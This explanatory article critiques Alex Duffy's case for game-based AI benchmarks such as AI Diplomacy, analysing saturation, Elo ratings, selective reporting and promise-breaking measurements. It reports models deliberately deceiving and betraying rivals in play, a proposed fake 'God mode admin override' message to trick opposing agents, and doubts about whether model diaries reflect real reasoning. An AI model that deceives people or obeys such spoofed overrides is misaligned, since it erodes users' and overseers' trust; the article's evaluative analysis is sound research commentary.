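# Alex Duffy's case that games make better AI benchmarks than static tests

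## Why does Duffy think static tests fail?

Since June 2025, Alex Duffy, a writer and company founder, has argued that people can no longer learn much about the best AI models from static tests, and would learn more by watching models play games against each other. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and researchers compare them with benchmarks, which are standard tests given to each model. Most benchmarks are static tests, in which the questions and right answers are set in advance and a model's score is the share it gets right.

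A static test stops being useful at saturation, when leading models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. For example, language models now answer more than 90% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Another fault is contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data and inflate its score. If someone posts an exam question with its worked solution on a forum, and a developer trains a model on that forum, the model can recall the answer, so a correct response does not show whether it could have solved the problem.

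### Duffy's work and his stake in the argument

Duffy led AI training and consulting at Every, a company that publishes a newsletter, makes software and advises other firms on using AI. Earlier, he cofounded AI Camp, where students built AI products, and was vice president of AI at Salt AI, according to AI Engineer's *Bio, Work & Ideas*. In June 2025, he and Every launched AI Diplomacy, an open-source version of the board game Diplomacy in which language models negotiate and fight over a map of Europe in 1901.

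The project became a company, Good Start Labs. Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025) reported that it spun out of Every in October 2025 with $3.6 million from General Catalyst, Inovia, Every and a group of angel investors. The company sells game-based evaluation and training to AI developers, so Duffy sells a replacement for the static tests he criticises. He has named OpenAI and Cohere as labs he has worked with. Every publishes his essays and owns part of the company, and its chief executive, Dan Shipper, interviewed him about it on Every's podcast. The core of Duffy's argument is about four months older than the company, which counts somewhat in its favour, but it still needs support from people with no financial stake in it.

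He has made the case in pieces, over about eight months:

- Early June 2025: a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in San Francisco, *Benchmarks Are Memes*, which has the fullest version of the argument.
- 5 June 2025: the launch essay, *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy*, which appears with Every's *AI Diplomacy* page.
- 25 June 2025: *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, on the lessons of building it, which stands in the list of his articles on Every's *Alex Duffy* page.
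- 15 August 2025: *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*.
- 15 October 2025: the podcast with Shipper, whose transcript is Every's *We Taught AI to Play Games* (2025).
- 14 November 2025: *AI Ran Out of Internet. Now It's Learning by Playing Games Again*, the first of a column called Playtesting.
- 3 February 2026: *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*.

The February essay repeats the complaint about static tests and gives a new reason for it. His later pieces cover other subjects. *The Market for Making AI Better* (April 2026) is about selling company data to AI labs. *Notes From the Foothills of the Singularity* (May) reports on Google's developer conference, mentions games once, and doesn't discuss the argument about benchmarks.

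### The argument, step by step

"Most benchmarks are failing us," Duffy wrote in the launch essay, because models now routinely ace tests that used to be the gold standard. His best evidence is that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, had taken down its popular leaderboard of language models, and an employee said that benchmarks have to keep up as capabilities change. He also quotes a researcher who announced, when Claude 4 came out, that they no longer cared about current benchmarks, though this reflects the researcher's attitude more than any measurement of the benchmarks.

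Duffy's talk adds that benchmarks grew out of older machine learning, in which researchers trained a system on one set of examples and tested it on another. The resulting tests were, in his words, "structured very much like standardized tests and language models are really good at that". He sees little left to learn near the top of the scale, and told the audience that the difference between 96% and 98% is not a big deal.

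Duffy next argues that AI labs optimise for whatever people treat as an important metric, so whoever picks the metric shapes the technology. In the talk he illustrated the danger with a version of ChatGPT that, in the spring of 2025, agreed with users however bad their ideas were. He said that OpenAI had judged the model by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people give a thumbs up to agreement. The conference's editors corrected him in the write-up of *Benchmarks Are Memes* (2025), noting that by OpenAI's own account, user feedback was one reward signal among several interacting changes. The example also fits poorly in a case against static tests, because the ratings are live human judgments with no fixed questions behind them. It suggests that other kinds of measure can distort a model too.

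Duffy says that "benchmarks are memes," the line that gave the talk its title. He uses "memes" as the biologist Richard Dawkins did in the 1970s, to mean ideas that spread from person to person. For a year or more, the programmer Simon Willison had been asking language models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Others picked up the test, and Google mentioned it in a conference keynote in May 2025. Counting the Rs in "strawberry" spread in the same way, as an easy question that models famously got wrong. Duffy says models had stopped getting it wrong by the time of the talk.

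Duffy draws a benchmark's life cycle as a curve. One person has an idea for a test, other people adopt it, developers train or test their models on it, and eventually it saturates. In June 2025 he put the task of generating a video of someone counting aloud from one to ten near the start of the curve, because video models still failed at it. He put playing Pokémon about midway. SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from the GPT-3 era, was at the end because models had become too good at it for people to keep using it.

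A training trick drives a test along the curve. If a model manages a task only 10% of the time, a developer can have it try a thousand times, keep the hundred or so successes, and train the next model on those. Duffy writes that the new model may succeed 90% of the time or more. These figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. The method also works only where somebody can tell a success from a failure. A line of code can check a count of the Rs in "strawberry", but judging a drawing of a pelican is a matter of opinion.

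Duffy's meme argument explains why popular benchmarks wear out, but it applies to games as well as static tests. His own curve includes Pokémon, which is a game. Anything that can score a model can also help to train it, and Duffy presents this as an advantage of games, which he called "both the evaluation and the training arena in one" on the podcast. He needs the separate point that a fixed exam has a ceiling to explain why static tests should wear out and games should not.

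Duffy accepts that tests become saturated. "But that's okay", he said in the talk, because someone wondered whether AI could do a thing they cared about, and now it can. On this view, a saturated test no longer works as a measurement because AI has learned to do what it tested.

### The later reasons

By August 2025 Duffy had broadened his complaint, writing that benchmarks "only check facts" while games reveal how a model behaves. This is too strong as stated, and it contradicts his own talk, in which he had praised SWE-bench for trying to resemble what people do in the real world. SWE-bench tests whether models can repair faults in real software, which takes more than reciting facts.

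Duffy gave a more interesting reason in February 2026. He argued that what users want from AI shifts faster than tests can measure, "so static benchmarks ...". By this argument, a test can become outdated while every model still scores badly on it, because its answer key no longer matches what users want. His example is humour. Good Start Labs has AI agents play Bad Cards, a party game in which people vote for the funniest answer, and he says the votes show that tastes change over time. A fixed list of funny answers would become outdated, but it is harder to see how the argument applies to a chemistry question or a broken program. Every advertised the essay as explaining why the benchmarks in use "are already obsolete", which is a stronger claim than the essay makes.

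Duffy also notes that LM Arena, a project that ranks models by public vote, had just raised $150 million on the same premise, which shows that investors believe it. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced the company's own arena for games between models, says that human-judged tests deal with memorisation and saturation but introduce the subjectivity of human preferences.

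### Who said what about teaching to the test

Shipper put the complaint most bluntly. On the podcast, he said that static evaluations saturate easily and compared them to the SAT, the American college admissions exam. He said a developer can teach to the test until a model gets a huge score on SWE-bench but is "actually not that good in the real world". Duffy replied "to your point" and then talked about what one can observe in a game.

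*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and five colleagues, 2026) describes Diplomacy as "Resistant to Memorization" and says the game's open-ended nature makes it impossible to solve by memorising training data. Duffy comes closest to this claim in a solo essay from August 2025, where he writes that simple rules with open-ended play expose "real reasoning, not memorized answers". In the June talk and the open part of the launch essay, he describes labs training on benchmarks openly and doesn't mention leaked answers.

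These are two different complaints, and I'd-rather-not-choose is not an option for anyone designing a test.

Duffy thinks static tests fail because scores and ability rise together until the test has nothing left to measure. Fixing this requires harder questions. Shipper's objection is that scores rise while ability doesn't, which fresh questions, kept secret, would address.

### How static tests have fared since

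Evidence since 2025 mostly supports Duffy's point about saturation. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes GPQA as clearly saturated, along with many classic reasoning tests in science, mathematics and coding. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that remained difficult for models for a long time. Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, which tests how well a model keeps track of a very long input, where earlier scores had been under 40%.

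But Epoch AI's diagnosis differs from Duffy's. It thinks one type of benchmark no longer works: text-only, easily graded questions that human experts can answer in a few hours and still answer better than AI. In its view, dropping any one of these requirements makes it possible to build challenging benchmarks again, often with fixed questions. For example, its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%. Epoch AI also lists games among several promising directions.

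Fixed questions are still hardest for models when they involve images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 visual items, five for each of 17 tasks, such as counting the separate regions in an image. GPT-5.5 did best of six leading models that summer, but it got only 9 items right (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the tasks. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. The study is small, but the gap is large enough for a small study to show. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short questions that people find easy, likewise reports consistent weaknesses.

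There is less evidence on contamination, and it is less direct. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) evaluates 39 models on tests adapted from human psychology, and the best, GPT-5.5, scores 55.9%. But models do well on Bongard problems, puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that separates two groups of pictures. The paper attributes this to benchmarks of this kind, and research on them, already being common. That is a guess, and it is equally consistent with models having had general practice with the format and with their having seen leaked answers.

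The best counterexample to Duffy's premise is the more recent *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 fixed prompts that people find easy. One task is to count how many of the coffee mugs shown have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the team at Google keeps about 80% of them private to guard against contamination.

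The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of this exam right on a single try, so by the usual measure it was nearly saturated when it came out. Kelly and colleagues then scored it in two other ways. The lenient score gives a model credit for a family if it succeeds at least once in four, and the top five reach 100%. The strict score requires success all four times, and the top five average 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores runs from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helps much less with perception than with text.

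Some of that drop is expected when a model must answer correctly four times in a row. If errors were random, a model that is right 96% of the time would do so about 85% of the time (0.96⁴), and a model at 98% would do so about 92% of the time. The reported range is close to that, so the remaining errors are scattered over questions that the same models usually get right. If the errors were confined to a few impossible questions, the strict score would have stayed near 96%. The difference between 96% and 98%, which Duffy dismissed, also grows to about seven points for anyone who needs four correct answers in a row.

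The exam did this without a game, using fixed questions, most of them secret, and stricter scoring. It may not stay useful for long, because the best model has fewer than eight points left to gain on the strict score and the exam's name could easily help it become a meme.

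## Why does he think games do better?

A fixed exam has a top mark, however strictly people score it. Duffy takes his alternative from sport, and makes the case most directly in *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, which Every published in August 2025. He argues that an athlete can credibly claim to be the best in the world because sport has "rules, clocks, standings, and tape you can study". The tape matters most here because an exam produces only a mark, while a game also records what a model did at each point, and a coach can go through that record to see what needs to change.

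His main example is GPT-5, which he says was a "patsy" at Diplomacy until his team told it to be aggressive. It then became a formidable player. Claude Sonnet 4 played fast and well with ordinary instructions. He therefore recommends GPT-5 to people who have time to write a careful prompt, and Claude to people in a rush. The games also showed him which models kept giving valid orders as the board filled up, and how their attitudes changed as they gained territory. Most came to see more of their rivals as enemies, while Claude Opus 4 grew friendlier.

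A developer could test much of this without a game, by giving a model the same fixed questions under two different prompts, timing the answers and counting the malformed ones. The change of attitude is harder to observe that way, because it requires rivals who react and something to win. Duffy's team could also freeze a game at one decision and replay it with different instructions.

Duffy's argument is weak where it moves from the game to other tasks. He writes that GPT-5's improvement "tells you how the model will respond to a real-world task". His support for this is that Every's own hands-on reviews, its "vibe checks", assess the same qualities.

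### How a promise decides a fight

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a great power in the Europe of 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, and the first power to hold 18 wins. A power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls. Each turn the players talk, then secretly write an order for each unit: hold, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit, or (for fleets) carry an army across water. They reveal all the orders at once. Every unit has a strength of one and each support adds one, so an unsupported attacker can't dislodge an unsupported defender. Players may say anything while they negotiate, and nothing they say is binding. The only luck is in who gets which country, according to Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008). AI Diplomacy is full-press, and each model may send up to five messages a turn, privately or to everyone, according to Every.

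Suppose a German army holds Burgundy and France wants to attack it from Marseilles. England has an army in neighbouring Belgium and promises to support the attack. If England keeps its word, France attacks with a strength of two against one, and the German army has to retreat. If England orders its army to hold, the attack is one against one and neither army moves. France has to write its orders before it sees England's. If France trusted England enough to send its army out of Paris, it now has a German army next to an empty supply centre.

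After the turn, an observer can compare England's message with its order. AI Diplomacy also has each model keep a private diary, which helps distinguish a planned betrayal from confusion. The editors of Duffy's talk point out that territory alone can't show the difference. They also describe a game in which o3 betrayed Gemini 2.5 Flash at the end, and Flash attributed the betrayal to a possible misunderstanding or typo. A model could define betrayal correctly on a written test and still make that mistake.

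### Five qualities of a good benchmark

Duffy's talk lists five qualities he wants in a benchmark, and his launch essay says that AI Diplomacy has every one he cares about.

- Multifaceted: there should be several ways to succeed, so that creativity counts. In Diplomacy, o3 won by building coalitions and scheming, and Gemini 2.5 Pro by executing its moves well.
- Accessible: spectators should be able to follow the test, and small models should be able to attempt it. Early on, the models choked on long tables of units and possible moves. The team replaced these with short written summaries after the researcher Sam Paech asked whether a person could play from them, according to Duffy (2025), in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*.
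- Generative: successful attempts should supply training data for the next model, as in his 10%-to-90% illustration. A game of Diplomacy leaves messages, diaries and orders, along with a result.
- Evolutionary: the challenge should deepen as models improve, so that nobody is left debating 96% against 98%. The opponents in AI Diplomacy are models too, so better models make for a harder game.
- Experiential: the test should resemble situations that models meet in the world. Diplomacy calls for bargaining with others whose promises may be worthless.

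His case that games will outlast static tests depends on the evolutionary quality, because it distinguishes games from other tests and most of the other qualities don't.

### Games for people outside AI

Duffy also wants people who don't work in AI to care about the results. He says that everyone from Every's clients to his barber asks whether they can trust AI and what their own role will be when it can do so much. The barber can follow a betrayal in a game, whereas a chemistry score doesn't help him much. Duffy's company, Good Start Labs, describes its aim in *AI Research Through Gaming* as "public AI benchmarks that feel like sports".

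Duffy and his cofounder Tyler Marques live-streamed the game on Twitch with a 3D map. In Every's *Transcript* (2025) of the podcast, he says the stream drew almost 50,000 unique viewers over a week. The "50,000 live viewers" in the subtitle of his June essay therefore seems to be a weekly total rather than the number watching at once. He says many viewers came from gaming, and that AI "became less scary" to them because they could see it make mistakes and choose poor strategies.

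This is his impression, and he cites no survey of the viewers. He adds that in Every's consulting work, too, the people who use AI tools fear them least, but that could easily be because fearful people avoid the tools. Every also advertised the launch by saying that the most successful models had learned to lie and betray, which may have left some viewers more worried.

Duffy's other example of public involvement is his mother, who teaches yoga. They asked five models seven questions about her work and compared the answers. She liked Gemini 2.5 Pro best. Her objections to the responses went into a reusable prompt, which she now uses to adapt sessions for people with different ailments. The example supports Duffy's view that people who know a subject should decide what counts as a good answer. But it doesn't support his case for games, since she got what she needed from seven questions and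 her own judgment.

### Trust in a game that rewards lying

Duffy wrote at the launch that he wanted to know which models were trustworthy and which would win under pressure. Diplomacy makes it hard to learn both at once. In its short rules, Renegade Game Studios tells players that lying is part of the game, but warns that a player who lies all the time will run out of allies. A model that deceives its rivals is therefore playing properly, and its lies may reveal little about whether it would deceive a customer.

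On the podcast, Shipper asked how AI companies should judge a model's trustworthiness in a game where it is supposed to lie. Duffy answered that it depends on what the company wants. A company that wants a model that never lies can change the rules, tell the model not to lie, and add a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to check that its orders match its promises. Training in that version of the game would reinforce honesty. A company that cares most about winning can leave the deception in.

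Shipper had asked how to judge a model, and Duffy explained how to make one honest, but his answer suggests a decent test. A tester could run the same position twice, once under the normal rules and once with an instruction never to lie. A model that breaks promises only under the normal rules is playing Diplomacy as the game allows. If it also breaks them when told not to lie, it is disobeying its instructions, which is a much better reason to distrust it.

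Shipper asked Duffy whether honesty learned in one game would carry over to other situations. Duffy answered from intuition. He said that as models grow, they seem to form one shared concept of a word like "large" rather than one for each language, so a model that plays Diplomacy while treating it as customer service might learn something useful for customer service. He also said that developers need to know they can rely on what a model writes in its diary, and that Anthropic is working on this problem. This matters for AI Diplomacy because it is hard to tell a lie from a mistake without a reliable diary.

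### The exam and the curriculum

By February 2026 Duffy had broadened his case to argue that games can train models as well as test them, under the headings "The game is the curriculum" and "The game is also the exam". A game gives a model a goal and feedback on its decisions, and training strengthens whatever earned a good result, including deceit if deceit wins. Rachel Braun, a producer at Every, gave Duffy the principle behind this: "You become good at whatever the system rewards." Arcee, an American AI lab, uses his Diplomacy environment to train its Trinity models, the largest of which has 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

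His example of the exam is Bad Cards, a game where players answer prompts such as "What's the secret ingredient in Grandma's cookies?" Good Start Labs' agents have played hundreds of thousands of rounds alongside two million people. In November 2025, Duffy reported that the best model, Grok 4 Fast, matched humans' choice of the funniest card 47% of the time. He took this as a sign that models had a lot of room to improve.

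It is hard to tell whether 47% is good, because Duffy doesn't say how many cards the model chose from. It would be slightly worse than guessing with two cards, but impressive with ten. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with baselines in *Cards Against LLMs*. They gave five leading models 4,947 rounds that people had played online, each with ten possible punchlines, and the models matched the player's choice 13% to 18% of the time. Guessing would score 10%, and picking cards by their general popularity would score 19%, better than any of the models.

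The two results aren't directly comparable. Fettach and colleagues asked models to match one person's pick, which is probably harder than predicting a favourite chosen by vote. Their data also can't show how often two people would choose the same card, so nobody knows what a good score would be. Some of the models' apparent taste came from the order of the cards, as DeepSeek favoured the third card on the list and Grok the last.

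Duffy calls humour "something you can't benchmark without getting people involved". But this test used saved rounds, so it needed people only once, at least until tastes change.

### Teaching to the game

A high score in a game means less if the model was trained on that game. If Arcee's next model does well at AI Diplomacy, it may have become a better negotiator, or it may just have had a lot of practice at one board game. Shipper made the same complaint about SWE-bench.

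Duffy replies that the skills transfer. He reports that a model his company trained on Diplomacy also improved on tests of customer support and industrial maintenance. If that result holds up, training a model on a game does no harm and may help it with other tasks. But he had to use standard benchmarks to show this, the kind he thinks are losing their usefulness, because a Diplomacy score alone can't show whether a model has learned anything more general than Diplomacy.

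Developers can also train models to do well in live contests that have no answer key. The best evidence comes from LM Arena's Chatbot Arena, where anyone can enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of that data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set that closely tracks the Arena ranking, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

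### Scores that move with the opponents

The evolutionary quality has a cost. If the opponents keep improving, a model's results no longer show how much it has improved itself. Elo, the rating system best known from chess, makes this easy to see. It predicts the share of games that player A will win against player B from the difference between their ratings:

expected share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

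After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more for an unexpected win. If two models rated 1500 play and the winner can take at most 32 points, the winner goes to 1516 and the loser to 1484. The average is still 1500, and it would stay there even if every model in the pool became far better at the game.

The table below follows one model through four cases. "Real strength" is on an imaginary fixed scale that nobody can observe, and the published rating is the rating the model would settle at if its opponents' average rating stayed at 1500.

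| Case | Model's real strength | Opponents' real strength | Share of games won | Published rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1500 | 1500 | 50% | 1500 |
| Only the model improves | 1600 | 1500 | 64% | 1600 |
| Everyone improves equally | 1600 | 1600 | 50% | 1500 |
| Opponents improve more | 1600 | 1700 | 36% | 1400 |

In the last row, the model plays better than it did at the start, but its rating is 100 points lower. Playing more games wouldn't fix this. Google's Game Arena runs over a hundred matches between every pair of models, which makes their ranking more reliable, but the ratings still only show how the models compare with each other.

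Duffy overlooks this in his November essay, where he uses Elo ratings to argue that professional Go players stopped improving around 1950 and started again after AlphaGo. Elo ratings alone can't show this, since a closed group of players can all improve while their average rating stays flat. The caption on his chart refers to better decisions, and decision quality is stronger evidence if someone outside the group graded the moves.

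The usual fix is to keep an old model in the pool, unchanged, for comparison. The comparison in Duffy's coaching essay is somewhat similar, with different models taking turns playing France against weaker opponents over 20 games. But a fixed opponent also limits what the test can measure. A model rated 400 points above it wins 91% of the time, and at 800 points the model wins 99% of the time and the test is saturated.

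Intermediate models can bridge the gap if strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. I wouldn't count on that in Diplomacy, where a model that lies ruthlessly might easily beat trusting models but fail against suspicious ones.

*Reevaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses a simulated example to describe the related risk that models maximising their Elo ratings may specialise in a few skills at the expense of others.

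### Publishing the best of many tries

Developers can also manipulate a live contest without training on it. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking, and they disclose this.

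They checked how much the practice could help by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was luck, but a company that could keep only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

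Diplomacy is more exposed to this, because games are long and a comparison may rest on few of them. A model with a true win rate of 50% will usually win between 6 and 14 of 20 games. A developer who ran 27 such series and published only the best would typically report 14 or 15 wins. Good Start Labs sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks, so it would have to publish every run to rule out such selective reporting.

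Duffy doesn't mind trickery by the players. He described a tournament in which people write the prompts for Diplomacy agents, and imagined an entrant whose model sends its enemies a fake "God mode admin override" message so that they treat it as an ally. He was happy to let such people compete, because he thinks it "will make the whole system better". The trick would expose a weakness in any model that fell for it, but the winner's rating would rise even though it hadn't negotiated anything.

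## What did his own experiments show?

Duffy's first results come from 15 games he ran before launching AI Diplomacy in June 2025. The games lasted from one to 36 hours, each with seven models from a pool of 18. OpenAI's o3 was the "overwhelming winner", according to the news site Firstpost's summary of his launch essay. Gemini 2.5 Pro also won, but none of the three Claude models did.

### How o3 beat Gemini

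In the game that Duffy recounted in his talk, Gemini 2.5 Pro quickly took 16 of the 18 supply centres it needed to win. Gemini depended on support from Claude Opus 4, so o3 offered a four-way draw if the players cut Gemini down. These games did not allow draws, and Duffy said on Every's podcast that the models were explicitly told this. Opus accepted anyway and withdrew its support. When o3 tried to take advantage, Opus called out the manoeuvre. o3 then eliminated Opus and went on to beat Gemini, which had come within one centre of winning.

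According to Duffy, o3 wrote in its diary that it had misled Germany on purpose, while Opus used its diary to celebrate the coalition's unity and the coming draw.

Shipper said on the podcast that Claude kept losing because it was too honest, but that doesn't quite explain this game. Opus believed an offer that its own instructions ruled out, and an honest player could have noticed the conflict.

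Fifteen games are too few to say much about most of the models. The games had 105 seats in total, so each model played about six games if Duffy shared the seats evenly. A model with an average chance of winning (one in seven) would win none of six games about 40% of the time. Three such models would all go winless about 7% of the time, so the Claude result is suggestive at best. o3's success is harder to attribute to luck. If "overwhelming" means at least eight wins, an average model would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of achieving that, even if it played all 15 games.

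The games weren't a controlled comparison either, because models met different opponents and played different countries. These differences could have affected the results a good deal. DeepSeek's R1 tended to change personality depending on the country it played, according to an Every newsletter that ElevenReader reposted.

### Was R1's threat "unprompted"?

Duffy opened his launch essay with a message from R1, which was playing Russia: "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." He wrote that an AI had decided, "unprompted", that aggression was the best course of action. But the standard prompt that Duffy and colleagues published two months later gives each model the goal of world domination and the advice to "Expand aggressively".

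The June games may have used an earlier version of this prompt, because the team spent months revising its instructions. The published version doesn't tell a model to threaten anybody, and the threat to burn the fleet was probably R1's own idea. But R1 may have chosen to be aggressive partly because it was following instructions.

### Twenty games as France

The paper appeared in August 2025, and AAAI, an AI conference, published it in 2026. It describes the team's harness, the software that presents the game to a model and turns its replies into orders. Its main experiment is much better controlled than the June games. The tested model plays 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly weak model with 24 billion parameters. Each turn has three rounds of negotiation, and a game stops in 1925 if nobody has won. Testing a model this way cost from $15 for Mistral-Small to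 $250 for o3.

Duffy and colleagues combine the possible outcomes into one number:

Game Score = years survived + supply centres held + years left when the model won (if it did)

The scoring counts years from 1900. A model that survives to 1925 with 16 centres scores 25 + 16 = 41. A model that wins in 1920 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

Survival earns a lot of points. France starts with three centres, so a model that survives without gaining any scores 28. Winning late adds little, because a win in 1925 with 18 centres scores 43, one point more than surviving with 17.

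The paper lists scores for 12 models, along with their ratings on Chatbot Arena:

| Model | Game Score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
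| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
| Mistral-Small | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The test separates the top six models from the bottom five, but the top six have overlapping margins of error, so it can't show which of them is best. Halving those margins would take four times as many games, which would cost about $1,000 for o3.

Duffy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.651 between the two columns and conclude that the game ranks models in line with their abilities. With 12 models, the 95% interval is about 0.12 to 0.89. The correlation also depends on the top four models. Among the other eight, whose Arena ratings are fairly close together, it is −0.06. A very high correlation would also have been a problem for Duffy, because a game that ranked models exactly as Chatbot Arena does would add little to it.

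o3 was clearly ahead of Kimi-K2 only when the players couldn't talk. In no-press games, which have no messages, it led by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), against 0.65 points (p = 0.79) with negotiation. Duffy and colleagues had suspected that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory, and they see this result as support. But the two leads differ by only about 2.5 points, and the p-values imply a standard error of about 2.7 on that difference. It could easily be chance, and negotiation may simply make the results noisier.

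### What a better prompt can do

Models in the early games kept ordering their units to hold, which gains no territory. Mistral-Small did so 58.9% of the time. The team rewrote the model's instructions in three steps, ending with lines such as "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", and the rate fell to 24.1%. The models may not have chosen some of these holds, because the harness orders a hold when a model keeps replying too slowly or with invalid orders.

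Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from three in ten games to nine in ten with the most aggressive prompt. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

GPT-5 gained more than any other model from the aggressive prompt. Duffy said on the podcast that it was very low on the leaderboard with the basic prompt and minimal reasoning, and "jumped all the way up" with the aggressive one. Every reported that in his August 2025 results, o3 led overall but Claude Sonnet 4 was best on the basic prompt, so the winner depends on which prompt the tester chooses.

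Duffy also coauthored a later paper that measured the effect, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Qwen3-235B ten extra pieces of advice on how to behave as France, and its average game score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. If the scores are comparable, a gain of that size would have lifted Qwen3-235B from seventh place to second in the table above. The researchers report p = 0.006, but that figure matches 20 games for each prompt, and they describe only ten. With ten, p would be about 0.05.

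Duffy embraces this. He thinks there is no best prompt, which is the idea behind his prompt-writing tournament, Battle of the Bots. He announced it for September 2025 with a $1,000 prize. In the podcast released in mid-October, he said the players would include Diplomacy champions and the event might already have taken place by the time the episode came out. He doesn't mention it in his February 2026 essay on training a model, and there seems to be no published result.

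### Broken promises

Duffy wanted to know which models were trustworthy, and the paper tries to measure this. One copy of GPT-4o picks out the promises a model makes as France, and another compares them with the model's next orders. Over eight games each, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises on average and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. Qwen3 and Mistral-Small fell in between.

These figures probably overstate betrayal. The judge is told to count phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as promises. If a model proposes a joint attack and calls it off after its neighbour refuses, the judge may record a broken promise.

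The four models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues think this suggests the models have some understanding of how promises limit their strategic options, since they broke the most restrictive ones more often. A simpler explanation is that staying neutral requires no particular order, while a support order is easy to get wrong. Only about half of the models' orders to support a move succeeded. The judge is given the promises and the orders but not the diary, so it may count such mistakes as betrayals.

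Three GPT-4o judges agreed on 84% of a sample of 50 messages, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance (κ = 0.5). Copies of one model can easily share mistakes, so a comparison with human judges would be more convincing.

In a separate study of persuasion, models sometimes won over hostile rivals, and lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument.

### Opponents that don't improve

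Using six identical, weak opponents reduces the variation between games. It also removes the "evolutionary" quality that Duffy relies on to keep games useful as benchmarks. Devstral-Small won nine games in ten, so models could soon reach the maximum score on a test that counted only wins. Game Score leaves more room for improvement because faster wins score higher.

Weak opponents can also hide how a model behaves under pressure. In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and threatened Italy, which Devstral-Small controlled. Italy met all its demands, but Kimi-K2 invaded anyway. In another, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia. o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Kimi-K2 agreed, although it could have defended itself. o3 then took Ankara as well. By the autumn of 1905, Turkey was out of the game and Kimi-K2 was passing o3 information about Italy. These are single games,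 and Kimi-K2 played a different country in each, but a benchmark against Devstral-Small alone would miss how it gave in to o3.

CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists later scores for 15 models, apparently from Duffy's environment. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast at 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%. The lowest score is 31%. CodeSOTA, which sells private tests to AI developers, doesn't explain what the percentages measure or how many games they are based on. If the scores are comparable, Claude had caught up with o3, and the test barely separated the leading models.

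### From Diplomacy to customer support

In February 2026 Duffy reported that training a model on Diplomacy had improved it at other tasks. His team fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, on thousands of rounds of the game. The model then did over 10% better on other games, such as the card game Hanabi and the word game Wordle. It also improved on Tau2, which simulates customer support conversations, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of industrial monitoring and maintenance.

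In the text of his essay, Duffy doesn't give the size of the Tau2 and AssetOpsBench gains or mention a control, such as a copy of the model trained on something else. His chart's caption refers to improvement on "certain benchmarks unrelated to gameplay", so the team may have tested the model on others where it didn't improve. There seems to be no technical report on these tests.

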